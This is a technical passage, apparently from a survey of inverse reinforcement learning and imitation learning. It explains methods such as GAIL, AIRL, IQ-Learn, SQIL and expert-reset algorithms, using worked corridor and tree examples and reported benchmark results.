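If no sample comes near the expert's trajectories, the network can keep lowering their cost without limit, because no term in the second sum counteracts this. Finn and colleagues found that this often happened with small batches and prevented it by adding demonstrations to the samples.

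They also penalize costs that change abruptly and, in tasks where the goal is to reach a target, costs that don't fall steadily along a demonstration. The second penalty makes the reward denser by building in the designer's assumption that the expert makes progress all the way to the goal, as a hand-made shaping reward would.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. After 90 sampled runs, the robot placed a dish in a rack in every trial, whereas with an earlier method, relative entropy IRL, it never succeeded after 100. With a cost function the researchers had written by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, the trained policy succeeded in 84.7 per cent of trials. But all the methods started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations,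 so the robot already moved roughly like the expert. The experiment doesn't show that the learned cost function could guide a robot that started with random movements.

The method produces both a policy and a reusable cost function, but the cost function may be reliable only near the trajectories used to learn it. When Finn and colleagues trained new pouring policies on the learned cost function without updating it further, the success rate fell to 34 per cent.

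### A classifier that supplies the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's method, replaces the cost network with a classifier, called the discriminator. It receives a state-action pair and outputs $D(s,a)$, the probability that the pair came from the learner and not the expert. The two players optimise

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

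where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much randomness the designer wants to encourage. Each round samples some trajectories, improves the classifier by a gradient step, and then updates the policy once with the reward $-\log D(s,a)$. The learner earns more for pairs that look like the expert's. (Many later implementations swap the labels, so that $D$ is the probability of "expert" and the reward becomes $-\log(1-D)$.)

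Write $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ for the shares of the expert's and learner's data that a given pair makes up. The best possible classifier outputs $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi + \rho_E)$, so the reward is

$$-\log D = \log\left(1 + \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\right).$$

The three-cell corridor shows what this looks like for a learner that presses at random.

| Cell and button | Expert's presses per episode | Learner's presses per episode | GAIL reward |
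|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, right | 1 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| Cell 2, right | 1 | 0.375 | 1.30 |
| Cell 3, right | 1 | 0.125 | 2.20 |
| Any cell, wrong | 0 | 1.500 in total | 0 |

This reward is dense and rises towards the exit, like the one from the first maximum entropy update. The learner can tell the two buttons apart in every cell it reaches. No one had to supply features, but the example is easy because the classifier can learn about each pair separately.

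### Why a perfect classifier is a poor teacher

In the corridor, the learner presses some of the same buttons as the expert from the start, but in a continuous environment its states may never exactly match the demonstrated ones. Whether a robot's gripper is a millimetre or a metre from the expert's path, a sufficiently flexible classifier can identify the learner with certainty. $D$ is then 1 for everything the learner does, and the reward is 0. This brings back the sparse-reward problem, because the learner gets no signal that a millimetre is better than a metre.

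Apart from the entropy term, the policy in Ho and Ermon's objective minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the learner's and expert's distributions differ. When the two don't overlap, the divergence takes its maximum value however far apart they are. Real classifiers never reach certainty, but they can get close enough to make the rewards for different learner states almost equal. Suppose the reward is $-\log D$, with $D = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the network's raw score. Two learner states with scores of 10 and 12 then receive rewards of about 0.00005 and 0.000006, and noise can easily hide the difference.

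A designer can limit the classifier or add noise to its inputs so that the two distributions overlap. The designer can also require the reward to change gradually from state to state. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty et al., 2021) lists how such restrictions correspond to different measures of the gap between learner and expert. The smoothness requirement leads to the Wasserstein distance, which keeps growing as the distributions move apart. Because the reward is high near the expert and cannot drop suddenly, it must slope upwards somewhere between the learner and the expert. But the slope follows the distance between states, so it can lead an agent into a dead end in a maze, just as a distance-based potential can.

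A classifier can also give a flat signal when the learner has succeeded. Once the learner's state-action distribution matches the expert's, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.69 for every state-action pair that occurs. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. GAIL therefore produces only a policy, and its reward is useful only during training.

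### A reward for staying alive

GAIL's reward is positive for every action. If the program treats the end of an episode as worth zero, the agent has a reason to prolong the episode whether or not the expert did. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) analysed this problem, known as survival bias, in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

Suppose the three-cell corridor has no time limit, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the learner always presses the correct buttons in cells 1 and 2. If it presses the wrong button in cell 3 each time and goes round again, each of the three presses makes up a third of its data. The correct presses in cells 1 and 2 also make up a third each of the expert's data, so the classifier cannot distinguish the learner from the expert in those cells. It gives a reward of 0.69 for each of those two presses on every circuit. The discounted return from circling forever, starting in cell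 1, is about 9.5.

The correct button in cell 3 becomes more rewarding the less the learner presses it, so the learner still leaves occasionally. Its behavior settles where leaving and circling are worth the same. With a perfectly accurate classifier, the learner then leaves on only about one in 8,000 visits to cell 3. Maximum entropy IRL would detect the circling because it compares totals per episode, whereas a classifier trained on equal numbers of expert and learner pairs compares only the proportions of those pairs.

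If every reward is negative, as with the logarithm of the probability of "expert", the bias reverses. The agent then does best to end the episode, even by crashing.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. They add transitions into this state to both the expert's and the learner's data, and let the classifier assign it a reward like any other state. An episode that ends after step $T$ then has a remaining return of

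$$r(s_T,a_T) + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-T}\, r(s_{\text{abs}}) = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r(s_{\text{abs}}).$$

A corridor agent that matches the expert now earns 0.69 at every step, including the steps after it has left, for a total of about 13.9. Circling still earns only 9.5, so the agent leaves. The designer still has to be careful if episodes can end in either success or failure. If both lead to the same absorbing state, the agent earns the same reward after a crash as it does after reaching the goal.

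### GAIL's benchmark results

Ho and Ermon reported the following average scores in 2016. Each demonstration consists of about 50 state-action pairs. The environment steps are those the learner takes during training, and behavioural cloning takes none.

| Task | Demonstrations | Environment steps | Random | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1 | 1.5 million | −200 | −137 | −102 | −99 |
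| Acrobot | 1 | 1.5 million | −200 | −131 | −77 | −75 |
| Reacher | 4 | 10 million | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 25 million | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 25 million | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 25 million | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 75 million | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an episode ends when the robot falls, so survival bias rewards staying upright regardless of what the demonstrations contain. This may have raised GAIL's score on Hopper, but it can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length. On Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target, GAIL did worse than random actions with 4 demonstrations and still did worse than behavioral cloning with 18.

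Mountain Car is the closest of these tasks to the corridor. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it receives −1 per step until it reaches the top or runs out of its 200 steps. The random policy scored −200, so it never reached the top. GAIL came close to the expert's score with one demonstration, even though its reward is always positive. An agent that lingers in the valley may produce states that are rare in the expert's data, which would make stalling there less rewarding than circling is in the corridor.

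But this is weak evidence that GAIL can solve tasks that can't be learned from a sparse reward. Ho and Ermon trained their experts by reinforcement learning on each task's own reward, including Mountain Car's, so that reward was already good enough to learn from. GAIL needed fewer demonstrations than behavioral cloning, but they report that it took about as many environment steps as training the experts had.

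### Separating the task from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the classifier a structure from which a reward can be recovered. Here $D$ is the probability of "expert":

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The networks $g$ and $h$ are meant to learn the task's reward and a potential function, respectively. The last two terms of $f$ have exactly the form of potential-based shaping. The policy trains on

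$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a,s') - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The ideal value of AIRL's reward for a given pair is $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, without the added 1 in GAIL's formula, so it doesn't flatten out at zero when the classifier becomes confident that the pair came from the agent. Raw scores that correspond to GAIL rewards of 0.00005 and 0.000006 give AIRL rewards of −10 and −12, a difference that an agent can learn from. Whether the reward rises toward the goal still depends on how the network extrapolates, because the demonstrations don't show which of two unfamiliar states is nearer to the goal.

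AIRL also keeps useful information after the learner has matched the expert. $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but in AIRL this requires $e^f = \pi(a \mid s)$, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. $f$ is near 0 for actions the expert always takes and very negative for those she avoids. In the corridor, this penalizes every wrong press, which is an excellent training signal.

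Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would survive changes in the environment, so they keep $g$ and discard $h$. They prove that in a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, and whose transitions meet a condition that the corridor satisfies, ideal training gives

$$g(s) = r(s) + \text{constant}, \qquad h(s) = V(s) + \text{constant}.$$

If the true reward is sparse, $g$ is therefore sparse too. In the AIRL paper's test, with 16 states and a reward for acting in one of them, AIRL recovered that single reward. This is useful for learning the expert's goal, but a new agent trained on $g$ alone faces the original exploration problem. The value function that would help the agent is in $h$. Keeping both parts gives a dense reward for the original environment, but that reward is less likely to transfer than $g$ alone.

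The constant can also cause trouble by bringing back survival bias in tasks that end, although it doesn't affect the best policy in tasks that never end. In the 20-cell corridor with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a reward of 1 for leaving, adding more than about 0.053 to the reward at every step makes it best never to leave.

In 2017, Fu and colleagues compared the methods using 50 demonstrations per task and the same number of samples for each. On Ant, AIRL with an unrestricted reward scored 1,239, GAIL 1,359 and the expert 1,538. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840, GAIL 1,643 and the expert 1,811. The experts' scores show that the setup differed from Ho and Ermon's, so the results in the two tables aren't comparable. Restricting AIRL's reward to states lowered the Ant score only slightly but cut the HalfCheetah score to 892. Another method, which classified whole trajectories, scored 461 on Ant and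 −671 on HalfCheetah. Fu and colleagues found that its classifier easily overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning signal.

### Reading the reward from the action values

Alternating between a reward and a policy can make training unstable. IQ-Learn, the method of Garg and colleagues, avoids the alternation by training a single network for $Q(s,a)$. In the maximum entropy model, $Q$ determines the policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. It also determines the reward, because the soft Bellman equation can be solved for $r$:

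$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, E_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Every $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward, so the algorithm can search over $Q$ alone. It maximises

$$E_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\, E_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\, E_{s_0}[V(s_0)],$$

where $\phi$ is a concave function that discourages extreme rewards, for example $\phi(r) = r - \alpha r^2$. The first term raises the implied reward on the expert's transitions, and the second holds down the value of the starting states. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$ and has the same solution as the two-player game. The guarantee applies to a table of values, and a neural network doesn't preserve the concavity.

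In the corridor, the value of a wrong button enters the objective only through $V$ of its cell, which the objective pushes down. The implied reward for a wrong press therefore becomes very negative, which gives the agent a clear signal in every demonstrated cell. But the objective has no term for states that the expert neither visited nor could start in, so if the algorithm trains only on the demonstrations, the rewards there depend entirely on how the network generalises.

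Garg and colleagues (2021) report that IQ-Learn beat earlier methods with a single demonstration and no environment interaction. On Atari video games, it scored 3 to 7 times as high as earlier methods with a third of the environment steps. Its implied rewards also correlated strongly with the true ones. The reward is reusable in principle, but Swamy and colleagues object that $Q$ mixes the reward with the environment's transitions. The algorithm has to learn about the transitions and then remove their effect, and it can make errors at both stages.

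### A reward of 1 for being the expert

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses fixed rewards instead of learning a reward function. It puts the expert's transitions in the agent's replay memory with a reward of 1, adds the agent's own transitions with a reward of 0, and trains by soft Q-learning on equal numbers of each. SQIL outperformed behavioral cloning and was competitive with GAIL on four image-based games and three control tasks. It learns action values and a policy derived from them, but no reusable reward.

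The agent can learn from the rewards before it reaches them. In the corridor, the algorithm replays the correct press in cell 20 from the beginning of training, even if the agent has never got past cell 3. The value then spreads backwards to any state from which the agent has found a path to a demonstrated state. Every wrong press leads to cell 1, which the expert visited, so the whole corridor is connected by such paths.

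In SQIL, every transition far from the demonstrations has a reward of 0, so the only signal there is value that spreads back from the demonstrated states. If the agent has never returned to the demonstrations from a region, it can follow only the values the network happens to extrapolate there. SQIL therefore replaces one distant reward with many along the expert's path, which is a large improvement if the agent starts near that path and a smaller one if it doesn't.

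Two identical transitions can have different rewards if one came from the expert and the other from the agent. As the agent improves, the average reward for acting like the expert falls from 1 towards 0.5. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training once the error in the value estimates reached its minimum.

Rewards of 1 and 0 also create survival bias if ending an episode is worth zero. With a reward of 1 for each correct press and $\gamma = 0.95$, leaving from cell 20 earns 1, while pressing the wrong button and circling forever is worth about 18.4. Adding an absorbing state with a reward of 1 to the expert's data would make leaving the better choice.

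### Rewarding what the expert does often

A more recent method learns a reusable reward without a game. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, train a network on the demonstrations to predict the discounted totals of features that the expert will collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This prediction is the successor representation, and it satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

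$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, E[M(s',a')].$$

Here $\phi$ is a vector of features that another network learns from the states. The reward is the length of the vector $M(s,a)$, which should be large where the expert spends a lot of time. The reward doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it.

A network may predict large rewards for states it has never seen. Azad and colleagues therefore add noise to the demonstrated states and actions and train the reward to shrink as the distance from the original pair grows. This gives the reward a slope near the demonstrations but has no effect much further away, and they warn that an exploring agent could find inflated rewards there. They recommend the method for offline training, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't explore.

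The corridor suggests another reason for caution. With a separate feature for each cell and button, and $M$ set to zero after the exit, the reward for a correct press falls from about 3.0 in cell 1 to 1.0 in cell 20, because the expert has less of the episode left. Since the reward is positive throughout and lowest at the exit, an agent free to explore would have an incentive to keep circling inside the corridor. An offline agent that sees only the expert's presses has no data about circling and may never learn that it earns more reward.

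In 2025, Azad and colleagues tested the method on expert datasets, scoring a random policy 0 and the expert 100. On eight standard tasks, agents trained on the learned reward did about as well as agents trained on the true one, and sometimes better. With one of the two learning algorithms, agents hammering a nail scored 117 with the learned reward and 71 with the true one. But cloning scored 114, so the demonstrations alone were almost enough to match the learned reward. The learned reward helped more on two harder manipulation tasks, raising the score from 51 to 71 for stacking cubes and from 20 to 52 for turning a faucet.

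The agents trained without taking any environment steps, but the researchers ran 25 test episodes after every 10,000 updates and kept the best version of each policy. A manipulation run lasted two million updates, so it used about 5,000 test episodes. Someone with only the demonstrations could not select policies this way.

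## What the inner loop costs and what it buys

Most of the methods described so far train a policy by trial and error on every new version of the reward. If that reward is hard to find, the agent faces the exploration problem that the demonstrations were supposed to remove, possibly in every round. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it trains without acting in the environment. Someone who already has demonstrations therefore needs a reason to choose a method that requires interaction.

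### An exponential lower bound

Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions standard IRL needs can grow exponentially with episode length. If the agent has $|A|$ actions and an episode lasts $T$ steps, then in some environments standard IRL needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to learn a policy that trails the expert by less than half of the best possible return.

The proof uses a tree. The agent starts at the root, and each action leads down a different branch, so after $T$ steps there are $|A|^T$ leaves, with one path to each. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. The algorithm may choose only rewards that are 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. Since the demonstrations end at the expert's leaf, the outer loop can put the reward there immediately. But the inner loop starts with no information about which actions lead to that leaf, and it receives no reward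 on the way. With two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 leaves and each episode tests one, so this is the same exploration problem as the combination lock.

The demonstration shows all 20 left turns, so a policy cloned from it would reach the leaf on its first attempt. The theorem applies to algorithms that, like standard IRL, use the demonstrations to choose a reward but not while training on that reward.

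*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a binary tree to show how a wrong reward adds to the problem. Only the leftmost leaf has a true reward. The reward player assigns 1 to that leaf and 1 to another that the learner has never visited, perhaps only because of how the reward network was initialised. This second reward does not affect the measured gap between expert and learner, so the outer loop gets no signal to remove it until the learner visits that leaf.

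Ren, Swamy and colleagues add in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the expert doesn't have to be optimal under a proposed reward and only has to score higher than the learner's policies so far. If the spurious leaf has a reward of 2, an inner loop that looks for the best policy has to find that leaf. The outer loop then lowers that leaf's reward and may raise another's, which starts a new search. Ren and colleagues argue that any method that, like GAIL, improves the policy only a little in each round may still have to solve a hard exploration problem at least once.

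### When the inner problem is easy

In the three-cell corridor, a single update produced a reward that was 1 higher for the right button than for the wrong one in every cell, and even a myopic agent could learn from it. The tree is just as easy if the algorithm has a wider choice of rewards. Suppose there is a feature for each action at each branching point, and the learner starts by choosing at random between two actions. It turns left at the root half the time, turns left twice a quarter of the time, and so on. Subtracting the learner's counts from the expert's gives these rewards at the $k$-th branching point on the expert's path:

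$$r(\text{left}) = 1 - 2^{-k}, \qquad r(\text{right}) = -2^{-k}.$$

Left is better by exactly 1 at every point on the path. The agent can learn each turn from its immediate reward, so it makes 20 small decisions instead of searching through a million leaves.

The exponential complexity in the proof therefore comes from the rewards the algorithm may choose, combined with an inner loop that ignores the demonstrations. The inner problem is easy if the inferred reward separates the expert's action from the alternatives in the states the learner reaches, beginning with the starting state, and is no higher anywhere that neither the expert nor the learner has visited. In the corridor, this condition holds with a feature for each cell and button, but not with a single feature for the exit. With a neural network, nobody can be sure in advance that it holds.

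### Keeping up with the expert is enough

An inner loop that finds the best policy for every reward does more work than imitation requires. Suppose an algorithm runs for $N$ rounds, with reward $f_i$ and policy $\pi_i$ in round $i$. Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture that picks one of these policies at random for each episode. If the true reward $r$ is in the class that the reward player chooses from, Ren and colleagues show that

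$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[J(\pi_E, f_i) - J(\pi_i, f_i)\big] \;+\; T\,\frac{\text{Reg}_f(N)}{N}.$$

The sum is the learner's average shortfall against the expert under the chosen rewards. $\text{Reg}_f(N)$ is the reward player's regret, or how much larger the total shortfall would have been under the best single reward in hindsight. With standard update rules such as gradient ascent, $\text{Reg}_f(N)/N$ shrinks to zero.

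No policy in this bound has to be optimal for any $f_i$. In the tree, a learner that reaches the expert's leaf has no shortfall, even if a spurious leaf has twice the reward. The inner loop can therefore use the demonstrations to restrict its search to policies that behave roughly like the expert.

### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues use expert resets, which start training episodes from states in the demonstrations. Their algorithm MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming) works backwards from the end of the episode. For each step $t$, from $T$ down to 1, it does the following:

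1. Reset the learner to a state that the expert visited at step $t$.
2. Take one random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps.
3. After many such runs, choose the policy for step $t$ that leaves the smallest gap to the expert under the least favourable reward.

The learner can work backward along the expert's path, learning one decision at a time. In the binary tree, it starts at the last branching point, tries both actions, then moves up one point and repeats. This takes 40 short runs instead of up to a million full ones. In the corridor with a reward only for leaving, an agent that tries both buttons in each cell, from the last cell to the first, needs at most 230 presses. Of these, 20 are wrong presses and 210 are right ones, including the known presses that take the agent from each cell to the exit.

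The general bound for one step of MMDP is of the order of $T^3|A|^2/\epsilon^2$ interactions, times a logarithm that depends on the number of policies and rewards, where $\epsilon$ is the training error allowed. The bound is polynomial but still large. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, two actions and 20 steps, the whole procedure takes 64 million interactions, ignoring constants and the logarithm, while searching every path of the tree would take 21 million. At 50 steps, the procedure takes 2.5 billion and the full search about $6 \times 10^{16}$.

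MMDP trains a separate policy for every step, which is impractical when episodes last 1,000 steps. NRMM (no-regret moment matching) trains one policy for all steps. In each run, the learner starts in an expert state from a randomly chosen step, takes a random action and follows the current policy to the end of the episode. The algorithm then improves the policy using all the runs so far. Each round has the same bound as a step of MMDP, but the number of rounds depends on the problem.

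FILTER, the version that Swamy and colleagues tested, uses an expert reset with probability $\alpha$ and an ordinary start otherwise. They gave every method 25 demonstrations in five simulated environments. FILTER found strong policies significantly faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of the five. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked better than an $\alpha$ of 1 for walking and running, but an $\alpha$ of 1 worked best in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze to a goal.

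The AntMaze result is weaker evidence for resets than it first appeared. In a footnote, Ren and colleagues, who include all four FILTER researchers, explain that the strongest of these results also relied on training with the expert's transitions, a detail missing from the earlier paper. Without those transitions, FILTER scored zero in the large maze.

The guarantees also depend on the policies available to the learner. MMDP builds on policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), an algorithm for tasks with a known reward. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) give PSDP's guarantee under two conditions. The reset states must cover the states the available policies visit, and the policy class must be complete. A class is complete if, for every policy in it, it also contains one that takes the best action now, assuming the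 agent follows the original policy afterwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that PSDP can fail if the class contains an optimal policy but isn't complete.

MMDP is less exposed to this failure because it resets to the expert's states and has to match only the expert, so its policy class only needs to contain the expert's policy. Swamy and colleagues also suggest adding states from weaker policies when demonstrations are scarce. They conjecture that similar guarantees would hold, but the failure of PSDP is a reason to check that conjecture.

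A simulator can usually place the agent in any state, but this is often impossible in the real world. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to backflip, which nobody can reset to a state in mid-air. Even resetting a household robot to a given moment in a demonstration would require someone to put every object back where it was at that moment.

One way around this is to do the resets in a learned model. HyPER, one of two methods Ren and colleagues propose, fits a model of the environment to a mixture of expert and learner data, then trains the policy inside the model from expert states. The real robot only has to run the resulting policy and collect more data. The bound on HyPER's performance includes the model's error multiplied by $T^2$, so the method suits environments that are easy to model. In the large AntMaze, HyPER beat behavioural cloning without any real resets,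 while every interactive baseline scored zero.

### Expert transitions in the replay memory

A simpler fix is to put the expert's transitions in the agent's replay memory, as SQIL does, but label them with the current inferred reward instead of SQIL's fixed reward of 1. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) tests this with batches that are half expert data and half learner data.

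They also change the target for the value estimates. In continuous control, a separate policy network proposes the next action $\tilde a$, and early in training this proposal may be poor, which makes the value of a good state look too low. The demonstration records what the expert did next, $a_E$, so the target can use a soft maximum over both:

$$V(s') = \alpha \log\big(e^{Q(s',a_E)/\alpha} + e^{Q(s',\tilde a)/\alpha}\big),$$

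where $\alpha$ is now the weight on entropy. The table shows how many iterations each version needed to recover 70 per cent of the expert's performance. An iteration uses 5,000 environment steps to train the policy, and updating the reward takes another 10,000.

| Task | Maximum entropy IRL | With expert transitions | With expert next actions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
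| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

Expert transitions alone made almost no difference on HalfCheetah, and most of the gain on Hopper came from the expert's next actions. A memory with only expert data did worse than an even mixture of expert and learner data, probably because it had no learner data to pull down the value estimates elsewhere. All four tasks reward forward movement and have no distant goal, so they don't test the problem in the tree.

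Wu and colleagues point out that even if the inferred reward is high along the expert's path and low everywhere else, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may still have to search the other paths to learn that they earn little reward.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Wu and colleagues therefore want value estimates that are low wherever the agent has no data. Offline reinforcement learning already has algorithms that produce such estimates, because an offline agent can't try an unfamiliar action to check its estimated value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the lowest possible value is $-1/(1-\gamma)$. In the tree, the demonstrations never include a right turn, so a pessimistic agent assigns right turns that value and goes left without searching.

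This pessimism is the opposite of the optimism that makes the combination lock tractable. It helps here because the demonstrations already lead to the reward, so the agent doesn't need optimism to find it. Pessimism based on the demonstrations alone would be close to cloning. Wu and colleagues also run each policy in the environment and add the results to the data, which gives the agent examples of its own mistakes and how to recover from them.

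They counted the iterations the agent needed to stay at 90 per cent of expert performance for five in a row. Expert replay without pessimism took 148 iterations on Hopper, 92 on HalfCheetah, 597 on Walker2d and 113 on Ant. Using conservative Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm, in the inner loop reduced these counts to 99, 48, 107 and 52 respectively. They tried four offline algorithms on the four tasks, and 14 of the 16 combinations beat plain expert replay. Both exceptions were on HalfCheetah.

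In a small AntMaze maze, which is closer to the sparse-reward problem, the pessimistic method reached 97 per cent of expert performance, compared with 74 per cent for behavioural cloning and 21 per cent for expert replay without pessimism. Interaction was therefore worthwhile in this maze, but only with an inner loop that did not explore freely, since the usual inner loop did much worse than cloning.

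Staying near the demonstrations makes less sense if the agent can't reproduce what the expert did, for example because its body is different. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might need another route to the same goal, and they did not test the method on real robots.

Ren and colleagues' other method, HyPE, trains on expert and learner data together without adding pessimism. Their bound on its shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of inner-loop steps, under strong assumptions about the environment and the value functions the network can represent. In the large AntMaze, HyPE did better than the earlier interactive methods but worse than cloning, until Ren and colleagues added resets.

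### Shaping the inner reward

Potential-based shaping could also make the inner problem easier, since it changes the training signal without changing which policies are optimal. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, start with a reward $R_0$ that already makes the expert optimal, and add the potential

$$\Phi(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\max_a Q_0^{\text{rand}}(s,a) + V_0(s)\Big).$$

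$V_0$ is the optimal value function under $R_0$, and demonstrations can help estimate it. $Q_0^{\text{rand}}$ is the action value for an agent that acts randomly after its first action, and random trajectories can supply it. Cooke and colleagues derive the formula by minimising a bound on how hard a task is for common deep learning algorithms.

In the early cells of the corridor, a random agent's values are almost zero, so $\Phi$ is about half of $V_0$. A correct press there gets a shaped reward of about 0, and a wrong one gets half the penalty it would get under the ideal potential, so the agent can tell the buttons apart immediately.

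Cooke and colleagues compared three rewards on a deterministic 5 by 5 grid, training DQN 500 times with different random seeds for 50,000 steps each. DQN learned faster on the shaped reward than on $R_0$. It failed on a reward inferred by maximum entropy IRL, getting stuck before it reached the goal. All three rewards had the same optimal policy, so an inferred reward can preserve the optimal policy and still be harder to learn from than the reward it replaces.

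The experiment doesn't yet reduce the computation IRL needs, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. They calculated $V_0$ from the solved task, and an agent that knows $V_0$ has little left to learn. A practical version would have to improve its estimate of $V_0$ while the reward is still changing.

### How a cloned policy drifts

The usual argument for paying these costs is that a cloned policy's errors compound. Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is in states the expert visited, and that after one mistake it is lost and forfeits a reward of 1 at every remaining step. For small $\epsilon T$, the expected loss is about

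$$\epsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon T^2.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the clone loses about 0.5 in 100 steps and 48 in 1,000. If it could recover from each mistake immediately, it would lose only $\epsilon T$, which is 0.01 in 100 steps and 0.1 in 1,000.

This problem does not appear in the corridor, because a wrong press only leads back to cell 1. In other tasks, an agent trained in the environment visits the states that its mistakes lead to, so its training error already includes their consequences. Swamy and colleagues bound the loss of standard IRL by $\bar\epsilon_{\text{RL}}\,T$, where $\bar\epsilon_{\text{RL}}$ is the average gap per step in complete episodes. This bound is nearly true by definition. Making $\bar\epsilon_{\text{RL}}$ small is difficult and may require the exponential search.

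Swamy and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a grid of three rows. At each step the agent moves up, moves down or stays in its row, and the goal is to stay in the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the policies from step 3 onwards keep the agent in its row, but the policy for step 2 moves it down with probability $\epsilon T$. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of ending up in the bottom row and staying there.

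Cloning goes straight at step 1, because the expert did, and loses $\epsilon T(T-1) = 9.9$ on average. MMDP selects the policy for step 1 by running the later policies, including their faults. It therefore moves up first, which is safer because a move down at step 2 then ends in the middle row, and its loss is zero.

The example works because the available rewards match the real goal. A reward for being in the middle row would explain the expert's behaviour just as well, but under that reward moving up at step 1 is a mistake. The agent can safely depart from the expert's actions only if the reward class distinguishes the purpose of her behaviour from its details.

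### Why resets bring the quadratic term back

Expert resets remove the exponential search, but MMDP and NRMM can still lose up to $\bar\epsilon\,T^2$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average training error, which is the same growth as for cloning. Swamy and colleagues use an environment in which one mistake at the start ruins the whole episode to show that the bound is tight.

Suppose again that $T = 100$, and that a policy trained by NRMM makes this mistake 10 per cent of the time but is perfect afterwards. In training, only one run in 100 begins at the first step, so the mistake occurs in about one run in 1,000 and hardly affects the average error. In use, every episode begins at the first step, so the policy fails one time in ten and loses about 10 on average.

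FILTER includes ordinary starts to expose such mistakes. Its loss is at most the smaller of $\bar\epsilon\,T^2$ and $\bar\epsilon_{\text{RL}}\,T$, although Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on a mixture of starts makes either error small. They suggest using a larger share of resets when exploration is harder. The share could also fall from 1 to 0 during training, but in their experiments a fixed share of 0.5 did no worse than such a schedule.

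### What the comparisons with cloning show

In several of these experiments, the researchers had to make the task harder before IRL could beat cloning. Swamy and colleagues note that simple cloning matches the expert in their locomotion tasks with 25 demonstrations. They therefore replaced some of the agent's actions, but none of those in the demonstrations, with random ones. Ren and colleagues did the same in tasks with 64 demonstrations.

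Disturbances of this kind are realistic, but they favour methods that train in the disturbed environment. Wu and Choudhury use a tree in which 20 per cent of the learner's actions are random and one action leads back up to the previous branching point. The expert never slips, so the demonstrations never show it going back up, and the cloned policy can't recover. IRL with expert replay learns to return to the path. On HalfCheetah with 1 per cent random actions, Wu and colleagues' pessimistic method reached 107 per cent of expert performance, while cloning reached 78 per cent. Demonstrations of an expert recovering from slips might have closed part of this gap without any interaction.

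### When cloning is enough

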